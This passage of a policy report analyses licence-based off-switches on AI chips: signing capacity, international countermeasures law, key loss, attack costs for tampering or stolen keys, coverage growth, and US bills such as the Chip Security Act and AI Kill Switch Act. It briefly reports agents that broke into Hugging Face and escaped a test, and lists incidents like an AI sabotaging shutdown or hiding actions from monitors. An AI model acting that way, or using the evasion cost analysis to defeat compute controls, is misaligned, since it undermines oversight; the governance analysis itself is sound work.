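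**Release.** Signing one licence is quick, but restarting a large fleet may not be. A million chips with 10,000 security blocks each need 10 billion fresh licences after a full stop. A server built for two renewals a day produces about 230,000 signatures a second, so it would take

10^10 ÷ 230,000 ≈ 43,500 seconds,

or about 12 hours, even if nobody had to review anything. The authoriser would need spare capacity, or a list of hospitals and other urgent users to restart first.

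**Compensation.** At $2 per chip-hour, wrongly stopping 100,000 chips for 19 days would cost about $91 million in lost rent. A fee of one cent per chip-hour on a million chips in constant use would raise about $88 million a year, enough to cover roughly one such mistake annually, but not customers' losses, which could be much larger. The fee would also spread the cost over all owners, so if the aim is to make the authoriser careful, it should pay part of each claim itself.

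Deciding in advance how many signatures each step needs would also help. *Technical Options* suggests requiring a supermajority to change the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a number within a set range. By the same logic, a short licence for a chip that has passed review could need fewer signatures than permission for a very large new training run.

### What the law of countermeasures requires

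States already have rules for temporary measures, called countermeasures, that they can take against one another when no court can settle the matter quickly. A countermeasure would normally break an obligation, for example by suspending part of a treaty, but it is lawful because it responds to another state's earlier breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted the usual statement of these rules.

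The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (International Law Commission, 2001) allow a state to take countermeasures only against the state responsible for a breach, and only to induce it to comply (Article 49). Countermeasures must be temporary and, as far as possible, allow the suspended obligations to resume (Article 49). They must also be commensurate with the injury (Article 51) and must not affect certain obligations, including those protecting fundamental human rights (Article 50). A state must first ask for compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, except when measures are urgent (Article 52), and must end the countermeasures once the other state complies (Article 53).

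A reversible stop fits these rules much better than destroying chips does. If one company in a country broke a training limit, withholding licences from the data centre involved might be proportionate, but stopping every chip in the country almost certainly would not be. A short automatic hold, followed by notice and negotiation, resembles the exception for urgent measures. Once a breach had ended, Article 53 would also forbid an authoriser from keeping chips stopped to win unrelated concessions.

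The comparison has limits. The rules concern states, so a company that lost its licences could not normally invoke them itself. They also matter only if withholding a licence would otherwise be unlawful. A treaty would therefore have to promise renewals to members that complied, because a state that never promised to renew a licence breaks no obligation by refusing. The injured state also decides for itself whether there was a breach, without an independent ruling beforehand, and is legally responsible if it was wrong. That is too weak a safeguard on its own for a system that could stop thousands of foreign chips within days, which is why the appeal body matters.

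### When nobody can sign

All of these procedures work only if someone can still produce a valid signature. *Embedded Off-Switches* warns that an attacker who destroyed every licensing key would disable the chips permanently. The chips would be undamaged, but nobody could make the licence needed to restart them.

With shared signing, an attacker can block signatures without destroying every key. The formula for refusals also applies to lost keys, so under a three-of-five rule, losing three keys leaves too few to sign. Unlike a refusal, a permanent loss can't be reversed, which is another argument against setting k too high.

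Whether anyone could recover depends on the design:

- Security blocks have the authoriser's public key wired into the circuit. This prevents an attacker from substituting another key, but it also means that no successor can take over with a new one.
- Chips with Petrie's firmware design could receive new firmware containing a new public key, provided that the manufacturer still exists, still has its own signing key and is willing to help.
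- FlexHEG chips could accept new signers through an update, but enough of the old signers would have to approve it. They would have to replace a lost key while they still had a quorum.

*Embedded Off-Switches* proposes keeping several encrypted backups of each key in different parts of the world, storing and using them in certified hardware modules, and strictly controlling access to the buildings. Backups increase the risk of theft, but they help more against destruction. If each of five holders keeps three copies and k is 3, an attacker would have to destroy all the copies belonging to three holders, nine in total, to disable the chips. A thief would still need only one copy from each of three holders, and would have three places to try for each.

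The paper also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, as a defence against theft. This would also limit the damage if keys were lost by accident. With ten batches of equal size, losing one batch's keys would disable a tenth of the chips, though the holders would have ten times as many keys to protect. Some of the alternative security blocks rely on a shared secret instead of a public key, so the authoriser would also have to keep a copy of each of those blocks' secrets. At 10,000 bits per block, the secrets for a thousand such blocks on each of a million chips would take up about 1.25 terabytes. That is easy to store, but losing it would permanently stop those blocks.

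An authoriser can also stop operating while its keys are still secure. A treaty may collapse, a parliament may abolish the regulator, or a war may cut its staff off from the equipment. To prepare for this, every chip could be built with a second public key, belonging to a separate institution, that it accepts only after 90 days without a valid licence. Thieves would gain nothing by waiting, because the second institution could also refuse to license stolen chips. But honest owners would have to wait the 90 days too unless the chips had a baseline ruleset to fall back on, and each chip would need a clock that its owner could not move forward.

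The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues listed stolen keys, deleted keys and faulty updates among the problems that still needed research. If a chip's keys are hard-wired, the authoriser has to solve at least the problem of deleted keys before manufacture, because no key can be added afterwards.

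## Tampering, uncovered chips and the limits of control through hardware

Backup keys and appeal bodies matter only while licences control what the chips can do. An owner could escape the limits by defeating the control on its chips (a failure of security) or by using chips that never had it (a failure of coverage). Improving one does little for the other. Even an unbreakable control on half of the world's AI chips would leave the other half unrestricted, and controls on every chip would fail if one stolen key could unlock them all.

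### What attacks cost and how far they spread

| Class of attack | What the attacker needs | Chips unlocked by one success | Repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | Skilled engineers and time | Potentially every chip with that firmware | An update, if owners install it |
| Physical interference | A laboratory and chips to ruin | Usually one | Inspection or replacement of that chip |
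| Stolen licence keys | An insider or a break-in at the authoriser | Every chip that accepts the key | New keys, unless the old ones are hard-wired |
| Compromised manufacture | Influence over a designer or factory | Up to a whole production run | Usually replacement of the chips |

Ansari matches these attacks to three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded criminal groups could also physically tamper with selected chips. States have laboratories that can alter almost any single chip, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive even for them. The greater danger from a state is therefore that it compromises chips during manufacture.

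The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which spreads thousands of small locks across each chip, aims to stop anyone from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. Its main assumed adversary is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. Let F be the cost of developing an attack, c the further cost for each chip, and N the number of chips. The attacker pays

F + N × c.

With a stolen key, c is close to zero, so each additional chip adds almost nothing to the attacker's costs. With physical interference, c includes labour and the chips ruined in failed attempts. A budget of $1 billion allows $100,000 for each of 10,000 chips. If a chip costs $30,000 and a failed attempt ruins it, an attacker who succeeds less than 30% of the time will spend the whole budget on chips alone before succeeding with 10,000.

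Time also limits an attacker. A laboratory that needed two days per chip would take 55 years to work through 10,000 chips. About 110 laboratories could finish in six months, but the attacker would struggle to keep them secret.

An attacker can achieve some goals with far fewer chips, however. Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model from the protected system, and only a few to break rules on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Chip controls strong enough to prevent a secret training run may therefore be too weak to protect a legally trained model from theft.

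Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each of Petrie's security blocks, because protection against physical attacks takes extra circuitry. The design still seems workable with larger blocks, since 10,000 blocks three times as large would occupy only 1.5% of an H100.

Regulators would have to start with existing chips, although these are a poor guide to what a purpose-built lock could withstand. Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to current hardware can forge attestations, the signed reports a chip produces, and the discussion thread *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, a foundation for network security* notes that one such attack also affected Nvidia chips. These reports are therefore weak evidence if the chip's owner has a strong reason to lie and no inspector can visit.

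### Flaws introduced before a chip is sold

Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests, including detailed imaging, on about one in every thousand finished devices. If an attacker has slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^n.

The chance of detection is about 10% for 100 devices, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Sampling is therefore good at catching the large attacks that matter most for training, if the tests recognise the flaw. It fails if the flaw is in the shared design, because every device then matches the reference. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay on the protected areas that some processors use for sensitive work, describes the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with using these areas for monitoring.

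Rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to bypass the control. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, using two processors raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. But either bloc could lock the device without cause by making its own processor disagree, so the arrangement protects better against secret unlocking than against sabotage.

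### How quickly new chips replace uncovered ones

Suppose the world has an amount S of AI compute when manufacturers begin fitting the control to every new chip. If the total grows by a factor g each year, it reaches S × g^t after t years. The uncovered part is still S, ignoring retirements, so its share is

S ÷ (S × g^t) = g^−t.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and models, estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. At that rate, 19% of compute would be uncovered after two years. A later estimate put growth for all major chip designers at 3.3 times a year since 2022, and the most recent figure, in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is 2.6 times in a year.

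| Annual growth (g) | Uncovered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (a hypothetical slowdown) | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| 2.3 (Nvidia since 2019) | 43% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| 2.6 (latest year) | 38% | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| 3.3 (major designers since 2022) | 30% | 9% | 3% | 1% |

Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a constant rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate, so the 2.5 figure is fairly consistent with 2.6. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

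Manufacturers first have to design and make the chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites their estimate that sufficiently wide deployment would take a further four years. If development takes d years, the uncovered share t years after the decision is g^−(t − d), for t greater than d. With g at 2.6, the uncovered share would fall to 15% between three and a half and six years after the decision, depending on d.

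Delay also increases the number of uncovered chips. At the same growth rate, the world's compute would be about four times today's level after 18 months and 46 times after four years. Chips made during the wait would lack the control. Their number would fall only as they wore out or owners retired them, although their share of all compute would also fall as chips with the control were added.

The formula also assumes that manufacturers switch all production at once, but they sell old and new models side by side. According to Epoch AI's sales estimates, Nvidia was still selling the A100 at the end of 2023, more than a year after the first H100 sales. Petrie's firmware update could speed up coverage by bringing some existing chips into the system within months. But those chips would run without a licence until their owners installed the update, and anyone planning a violation would have good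 reason not to.

### Chips that would stay outside

Epoch AI's central estimates add up to about 3.6 million H100s and closely related H200s sold by the end of 2024, with an uncertainty of roughly 15% either way in a typical quarter. That is about 120 times the 29,000 chips that could perform 10^26 operations in a hundred days, so even a small uncovered share can be enough for a frontier training run.

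Governments could at least find out where most of these chips are. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, after which some chips might be recalled and retrofitted. They expect the census to have high coverage but not to rule out secret data centres, partly because governments can press companies to falsify records. Outsiders without such records know much less. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites.

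Chinese-made accelerators are a more lasting gap, since an American or allied rule would not put controls on them. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips China made itself. If a fraction c of new compute is covered, the formula becomes

uncovered share = (1 − c) + c × g^−t.

If all of China's 10% of compute stayed outside the controls, 23% of compute would be uncovered after two years at the latest growth rate, and the uncovered share would never fall below 10%. These figures are probably too high if only Chinese-made chips stay outside, because the 10% includes imported chips that a foreign rule might cover.

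In each of the first three quarters of 2024, Huawei's Ascend chips added computing power equal to about 45,000 H100s. Epoch AI's ranges are 27,000 to 46,000 for the main model and 5,000 to 19,000 for a newer one, though it warns against taking its Huawei ranges too literally. In theory, the chips added in those three quarters were enough for more than four of the 10^26 runs. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

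The experts Ansari surveys disagree about how soon China could catch up in chipmaking. Some say it is generations behind in key equipment, while others say its recent chips are approaching Western designs. One game-theoretic study found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's own industry. Compulsory off-switches could have the same effect, because they would give foreign buyers another reason to avoid American chips.

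A smuggled chip escapes the limits only if it was made without the control or someone has unlocked it. Nobody has exact figures for smuggling, but a single case may be less serious than it looks. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case mentioned earlier would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations. About a dozen shipments of that size, combined in one cluster, could perform the same number in a hundred days.

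Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards, even though the best ones approach data-centre chips in AI performance. They argue that inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice anyone assembling a large cluster of them. Small groups could still use a few cards to run or fine-tune models, and recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical.

### Controls in a few data centres or in all of them

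A government could introduce the controls first in the data centres that train the largest models. Aarne and Petrie think this would add little to ordinary verification, where chips report on their use but don't restrict it. A developer willing to break the rules openly would move to chips without the controls. The controls would mainly stop owners who had no other chips or who broke a rule by accident.

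Controls built into chips could also block the transfer of a model's weights to any device outside an approved group. If controlled chips were scarce, developers could prove a finished model's test results by running only the tests on them, rather than all of training.

If all chips had these controls, smuggled chips would still be subject to the limits. Without them, a state might claim that some of its chips had gone missing and secretly move them to a hidden data centre. If 1% of 3.6 million chips disappeared this way, the state would have 36,000, enough for the 10^26 run. Chips that need licences would stop working there, but chips that only report would keep working normally.

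The benefit of coverage therefore isn't proportional to the number of chips covered. Raising coverage from 10% to 50% may hardly inconvenience a determined violator who can still buy enough uncovered chips. The last few percentage points matter much more, and they are the hardest to achieve because they involve secret stocks and uncooperative governments.

### Heim's cautions and the replies

Lennart Heim, a compute-governance researcher, regards compute as an important tool for AI policy but has been cautious about enforcement through hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, calls remote enforcement by hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven", as Ansari notes. Supporters can point to the commercial precedents mentioned earlier, and CNAS (2024) adds the many video games that rely on a security chip in the player's computer. This comparison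 is useful because the security chip restricts the computer's owner. But a player who wants to cheat gains very little by defeating it, so its commercial success doesn't show that a lock on AI chips could withstand a $1 billion attack.

Heim and colleagues have also warned that regulators could not use protected hardware to check workloads in detail without seeing customers' code or data, though they noted that the technology was getting closer to allowing this. FlexHEG would address the problem by having chips prove narrow statements, such as that a run stayed below a limit. A large training run needs thousands of GPUs, but according to Ansari, the H100 generation's protected mode did not work across several. FlexHEG's approach is therefore sound in principle but depends on hardware that has not yet been shown to work at scale.

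Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield cautioned that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and that centralised control of compute could entrench inequalities of power. O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware controls might spare some countries from broader export bans, since a seller that trusted the controls could let its chips go abroad. They concede that governments would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing bans. Buyers in those countries would also exchange a ban for dependence on a foreign licence, which some might reasonably refuse.

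Finally, Heim and his co-authors expect limits on compute to become a less effective way to govern AI as training becomes cheaper and less centralised. O'Gara and colleagues instead conclude from the long lead times that researchers should develop the tools now so that governments have the option later. This is a good argument for building prototypes but a weaker one for selling chips with dormant off-switches, because an attacker could take control of a switch that the authorities never intended to use.

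### Copied weights and published methods

Stopping a chip does not delete copies of a model elsewhere. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can recall or patch every copy. The 200-gigabyte model in the earlier examples fits in the memory of three H100s. Comprehensive coverage might stop a group from training such a model, but it could hardly stop the group from finding three uncovered chips to run one.

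Changing a model also takes much less compute than creating it. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, about 290 chips could do 1% of that work in a hundred days. Immediately stopping a suspect developer's chips could therefore prevent a great deal of harm if the weights have not yet left the developer's facilities, but very little once they have.

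Published algorithms are just as hard to withdraw. If the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halves each year, as in the earlier example, a fixed stock of uncovered chips can train eight times as many such models after three years, even as its share of the world's compute falls.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements also help the developers with the most compute, who will stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence. How convincing this is depends on the danger. Better defensive AI may protect computer networks against a weaker attacker, but it may help less against biological weapons if a model with a fixed level of ability is enough to design one. In that case, the number of uncovered chips matters more than their share of all chips.

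Training methods that need less communication between chips raise a further problem. Ansari describes a distributed training run that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. Aarne and Petrie think that training a leading model across many home computers will probably never be feasible. Distributed methods have so far produced much smaller models than the leading ones, which supports their view. But a developer hiding a training run could more realistically use a few medium-sized data centres than thousands of homes, and the case for hardware control is weaker in that scenario.

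### Would a ban on permanent responses help attackers?

A rule that every response must be reversible would forbid chips from destroying themselves when opened. This would weaken protection against physical tampering, because the threat of losing the chip makes each failed attempt expensive. It would not affect protection against stolen keys or design flaws, since attackers can exploit those without triggering a tamper sensor.

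Suppose that one attempt in ten succeeds, each costs $5,000 in labour, and a chip costs $30,000. If every failure destroys the chip, an unlocked one costs

10 × ($30,000 + $5,000) = $350,000,

and $1 billion buys about 2,900. If a failure only locks the chip and the attacker can try again on the same one, the cost is

$30,000 + 10 × $5,000 = $80,000,

and the same budget buys 12,500. On these invented figures, banning destruction moves the attacker from well below the 10,000-chip mark to above it. If half of all attempts succeeded, the attacker would pass that mark either way.

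The comparison is unfavourable to the lock because it assumes that an attacker learns from a failed attempt and can try again on the same chip. A device that wiped its secrets and needed an authorised centre to restore them would be harder to attack repeatedly, and a thief could not easily send it to the centre. Wiping the secrets could also protect any encrypted model weights on the device without destroying the chip.

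Inspections would have to make up for the gaps in hardware controls. Aarne and Petrie say a system could work without a register of chips only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and disabled themselves beyond repair when attacked, the controls always blocked violations, and uncovered chips were no concern. They think these conditions are very unlikely to all hold when such controls first come into serious use. Regulators would therefore need a register and random inspections even if they allowed chips to disable themselves permanently. Banning this would mainly require them to inspect more often, which is possible only in countries that admit inspectors.

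## Laws and company policies that would put these controls on chips

No government appears to require AI chips to stop automatically when an owner breaks a limit or a licence lapses. The closest measures are American, and most would help officials find a chip without letting anyone switch it off. The table shows the status of four of them on 4 December 2026.

| Measure | Reporting | Location checks | Power to stop a chip | Status |
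|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Yes, of suspected smuggling | Yes | No | Leaders in Congress have reportedly agreed to add it to the annual defence bill |
| Foster's licensing plan | Not known | Not known | Probably, since chips would need a licence | No published text; promised for 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, of serious incidents | No | No, but officials could order a developer to stop an AI system | In a House committee |
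| Nvidia's policy for some overseas cloud providers | Yes, for government audits | Yes | No | Announced on 30 November; no start date given |

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to keep smugglers from moving American AI chips to China. The original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before companies export them. The verification techniques only have to be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

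A substitute text from that July, the House Rules Committee's *DRAFT ANS FOR CHIP SECURITY ACT* (2025), lists several ways to comply. Inspectors could visit the buyer's site, an American company could certify that it still controls its chips, or the chip could answer timed messages from a landmark server, the method described earlier. The first two require no change to the chip. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the timed messages are the hardest of these methods to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that they are also the cheapest.

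The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The bill would require location verification and make chipmakers report credible information about smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could penalise violations.

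Supporters then tried to pass the act as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate's version of the bill contained it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version. Congress had not released or passed that version by 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but the details could still change.

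If officials used the act to trace a chip to a forbidden country, the chip would keep working. They could investigate the seller or block its future exports, but this is the slow enforcement that controls built into chips are meant to improve on.

The bill leaves a route to stronger controls. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Commerce Department would have a year to study further security mechanisms, including their reliability, their effect on performance and the cost of defeating them on a large scale. It could then require chips to include the ones it chose, no later than two years after the study. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists throttling among the measures that the bill defers to a study. If the final text keeps these provisions and becomes law in December 2026, the department could make throttling compulsory on new chips by the end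 of 2029, apparently without another vote in Congress. CSIS also notes that the draft doesn't settle what happens if owners fake their chips' location signals.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, will propose a stricter measure next year. It would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. Foster has wanted something similar since at least May 2025. His first plan, described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, would also have kept unlicensed chips from starting up, but the Chip Security Act deals only with location.

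Foster has not published a text, so the most important details are unknown, including who would sign the licences, how long each would last, whether chips already in use would need one, and how an owner could appeal against a refusal. The phrase "before connecting" also leaves open whether a chip would check its licence again after starting. A single check at startup would catch a thief who stole a chip running under a genuine licence, because the thief would have to restart it. But an owner who lost official approval could keep running the chip for as long as the power stayed on. To stop that owner, the licence would have to expire during use, as in Petrie's designs.

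Foster's party will control the House from January 2027, which should help him get a hearing. The Senate and the president would still have to agree to the plan.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The act covers AI systems regardless of the chips they run on. The version on Lieu's website, dated ten days before he introduced it, would require a developer to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the system (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as reducing the computing power a model receives or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

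Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out any order and that the department would have no direct access to its servers. The developer could therefore comply entirely in software and use the idle chips for other work, as Anthropic could after the June 2026 order on its models. This makes the act more precise than a control that halts a chip, but it depends on the developer's cooperation, whereas a licensed chip stops even if its owner refuses. A developer that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, about four times the rent on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, but only after notice and a chance to be heard. An order would also be of no use against a thief running a stolen copy of the model.

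#### Which systems it covers

The act would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 50 million chip-hours. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, the threshold is

50 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

a little below the 10^26 in the earlier examples. A threshold in dollars rises as computing gets cheaper. If prices halved, a developer could do 1.44 × 10^26 operations before the act applied. The department would have to update the definitions every year, so it could correct for this.

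The operator must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects few companies to meet that test. Read literally, the test could exempt a successful developer's new model, which would have no revenue from the previous year. It would also exempt a model that a company used only internally.

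The department could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. The department could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

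#### Review and duration

A developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but the request would not suspend the order. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, though the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

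The bill sets no time limit for an order and no conditions for lifting one. It does require the ordered action to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which would give a developer grounds to challenge a shutdown that continued after the danger had passed. It also requires the developer to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown would be technically reversible. But nobody has to review a shutdown again after the first week, so it could last much longer than the incident that caused it.

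In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. The Hugging Face timeline supports him, because even OpenAI did not trace the attack to its agents until a week after it ended. He also worries that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. One clause adds to that concern because it would not count a technical defect as a violation if the developer corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, and this seems to include a shutdown mechanism that failed when someone needed it.

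The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, he would have to introduce it again.

### Nvidia's policy on tracking

Nvidia rejected kill switches in a 2025 statement responding to questions from Chinese authorities. Transformer reports that the statement also denied that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors and explained why the company thought kill switches and backdoors were bad ideas for GPUs. Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service described earlier, fits that position. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service cannot disable a chip or change how it behaves. It was also optional at first.

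Nvidia made its tracking tool less optional in November 2026. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must now reportedly enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips a provider has and where they are. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery.

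The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than 3% of the roughly 3.6 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024, and the company has sold many more chips since. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that the service's cryptographic attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Location reports from the older H100s and H200s are therefore presumably easier to fake.

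Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The obvious penalty would be to refuse further sales. That would matter a lot to a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but very little to a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

### The objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 because it considered the requirements untested and possibly infeasible. In July 2025, it and other trade groups had asked for a full technical review before any legislation. The CAIS Action Fund replies that Nvidia itself has called software-based location checks technically feasible, and that prototypes already work on H100s. It also argues that the industry is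 demanding validation on a global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. Google already tracks AI chips in its own data centres, according to Reuters. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Nvidia's new policy makes the SIA's claim of infeasibility hard to defend for ordinary customers. The objection is stronger for owners who try to deceive the system, because a tool that works on 100,000 cooperative customers' chips has not been tested against deception. The 180-day deadline could also be too short if secure tracking needed new hardware, which usually takes two to three years to design. Supporters expect a firmware update to be enough, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that the update could take as little as six months and cost less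 than a million dollars.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to chip licensing in 2024. Castro argues in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that licensing would make American chips more expensive and leave foreign users afraid that Washington could shut down their computers. He points out that American officials have raised the same fear about Chinese-made cranes and internet-connected cars. He is less critical of RAND's other proposal, which would restrict only connections between chips.

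Supporters of the Chip Security Act can fairly answer that it contains no such switch. The CAIS Action Fund adds that the bill does not mandate a particular technology and would allow on-site audits for disconnected data centres. These points do not address Castro's objection to operating licences, which Foster now proposes. The best reply to that objection is O'Gara and colleagues' argument that reliable controls could replace export bans, though buyers would still be dependent in the way Castro describes.

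China's cyberspace regulator questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025, and Transformer suggests that the American tracking bill contributed to its concerns. Supporters correctly reply that measuring a chip's distance from a server requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. But the bill also includes a study of further mechanisms, and one of its sponsors is already planning licences, so China has some reason to suspect that location checks are a first step.

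A disagreement about how much smuggling there is underlies these arguments. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that investigators had found an insignificant amount. In March, the US Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. If these allegations are accurate, Nvidia's description is hard to defend.

### How fear of a shutdown could reduce coverage

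A control protects nothing if buyers choose chips without it. Suppose 90% of new compute has a control and the world's total grows 2.6 times a year. By the earlier formula, 23% of compute is still uncovered after two years. If worried buyers move another tenth of new compute to suppliers that don't use the control, the covered share of new compute falls to 80%, and the uncovered share of the total is

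0.2 + 0.8 × 2.6^−2 ≈ 32%.

In the long run, it could not fall below 20%, twice the earlier minimum. The buyers who left would probably include governments that feared American pressure and anyone who planned to break a limit. Their money would help the other suppliers improve their chips, which would make it easier for the next buyers to leave.

Few large buyers could switch to Huawei's chips today. FDD Action quotes an estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Even if a buyer accepted weaker chips, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would use more than six months of Huawei's entire output at its 2024 rate. Buyers are more likely to keep old chips for longer, buy second-hand ones, or place large orders before a new rule takes effect. All of these would also increase the stock of chips the rule doesn't cover, at least for a few years.

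The effect should be much smaller for location checks than for licences. A company that keeps its chips where it said it would has little to lose from a location check, whereas a licence would let someone else decide whether its data centre runs. But buyers may not trust that distinction. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees worries about tracking and backdoors as the same problem, a loss of trust among overseas customers. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models gave those customers a reason to worry.

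Export restrictions could make buyers more willing to accept some of these controls. The Standard reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new limits on exports of advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, where Chinese companies have rented computing power. If the department approved sales there more readily for chips whose location could be verified, a Malaysian buyer might accept a tracked American chip to avoid a long wait for approval. The buyer would be harder to persuade to accept a chip that Washington could stop, unless the buyer's own government also had a say in the licences.
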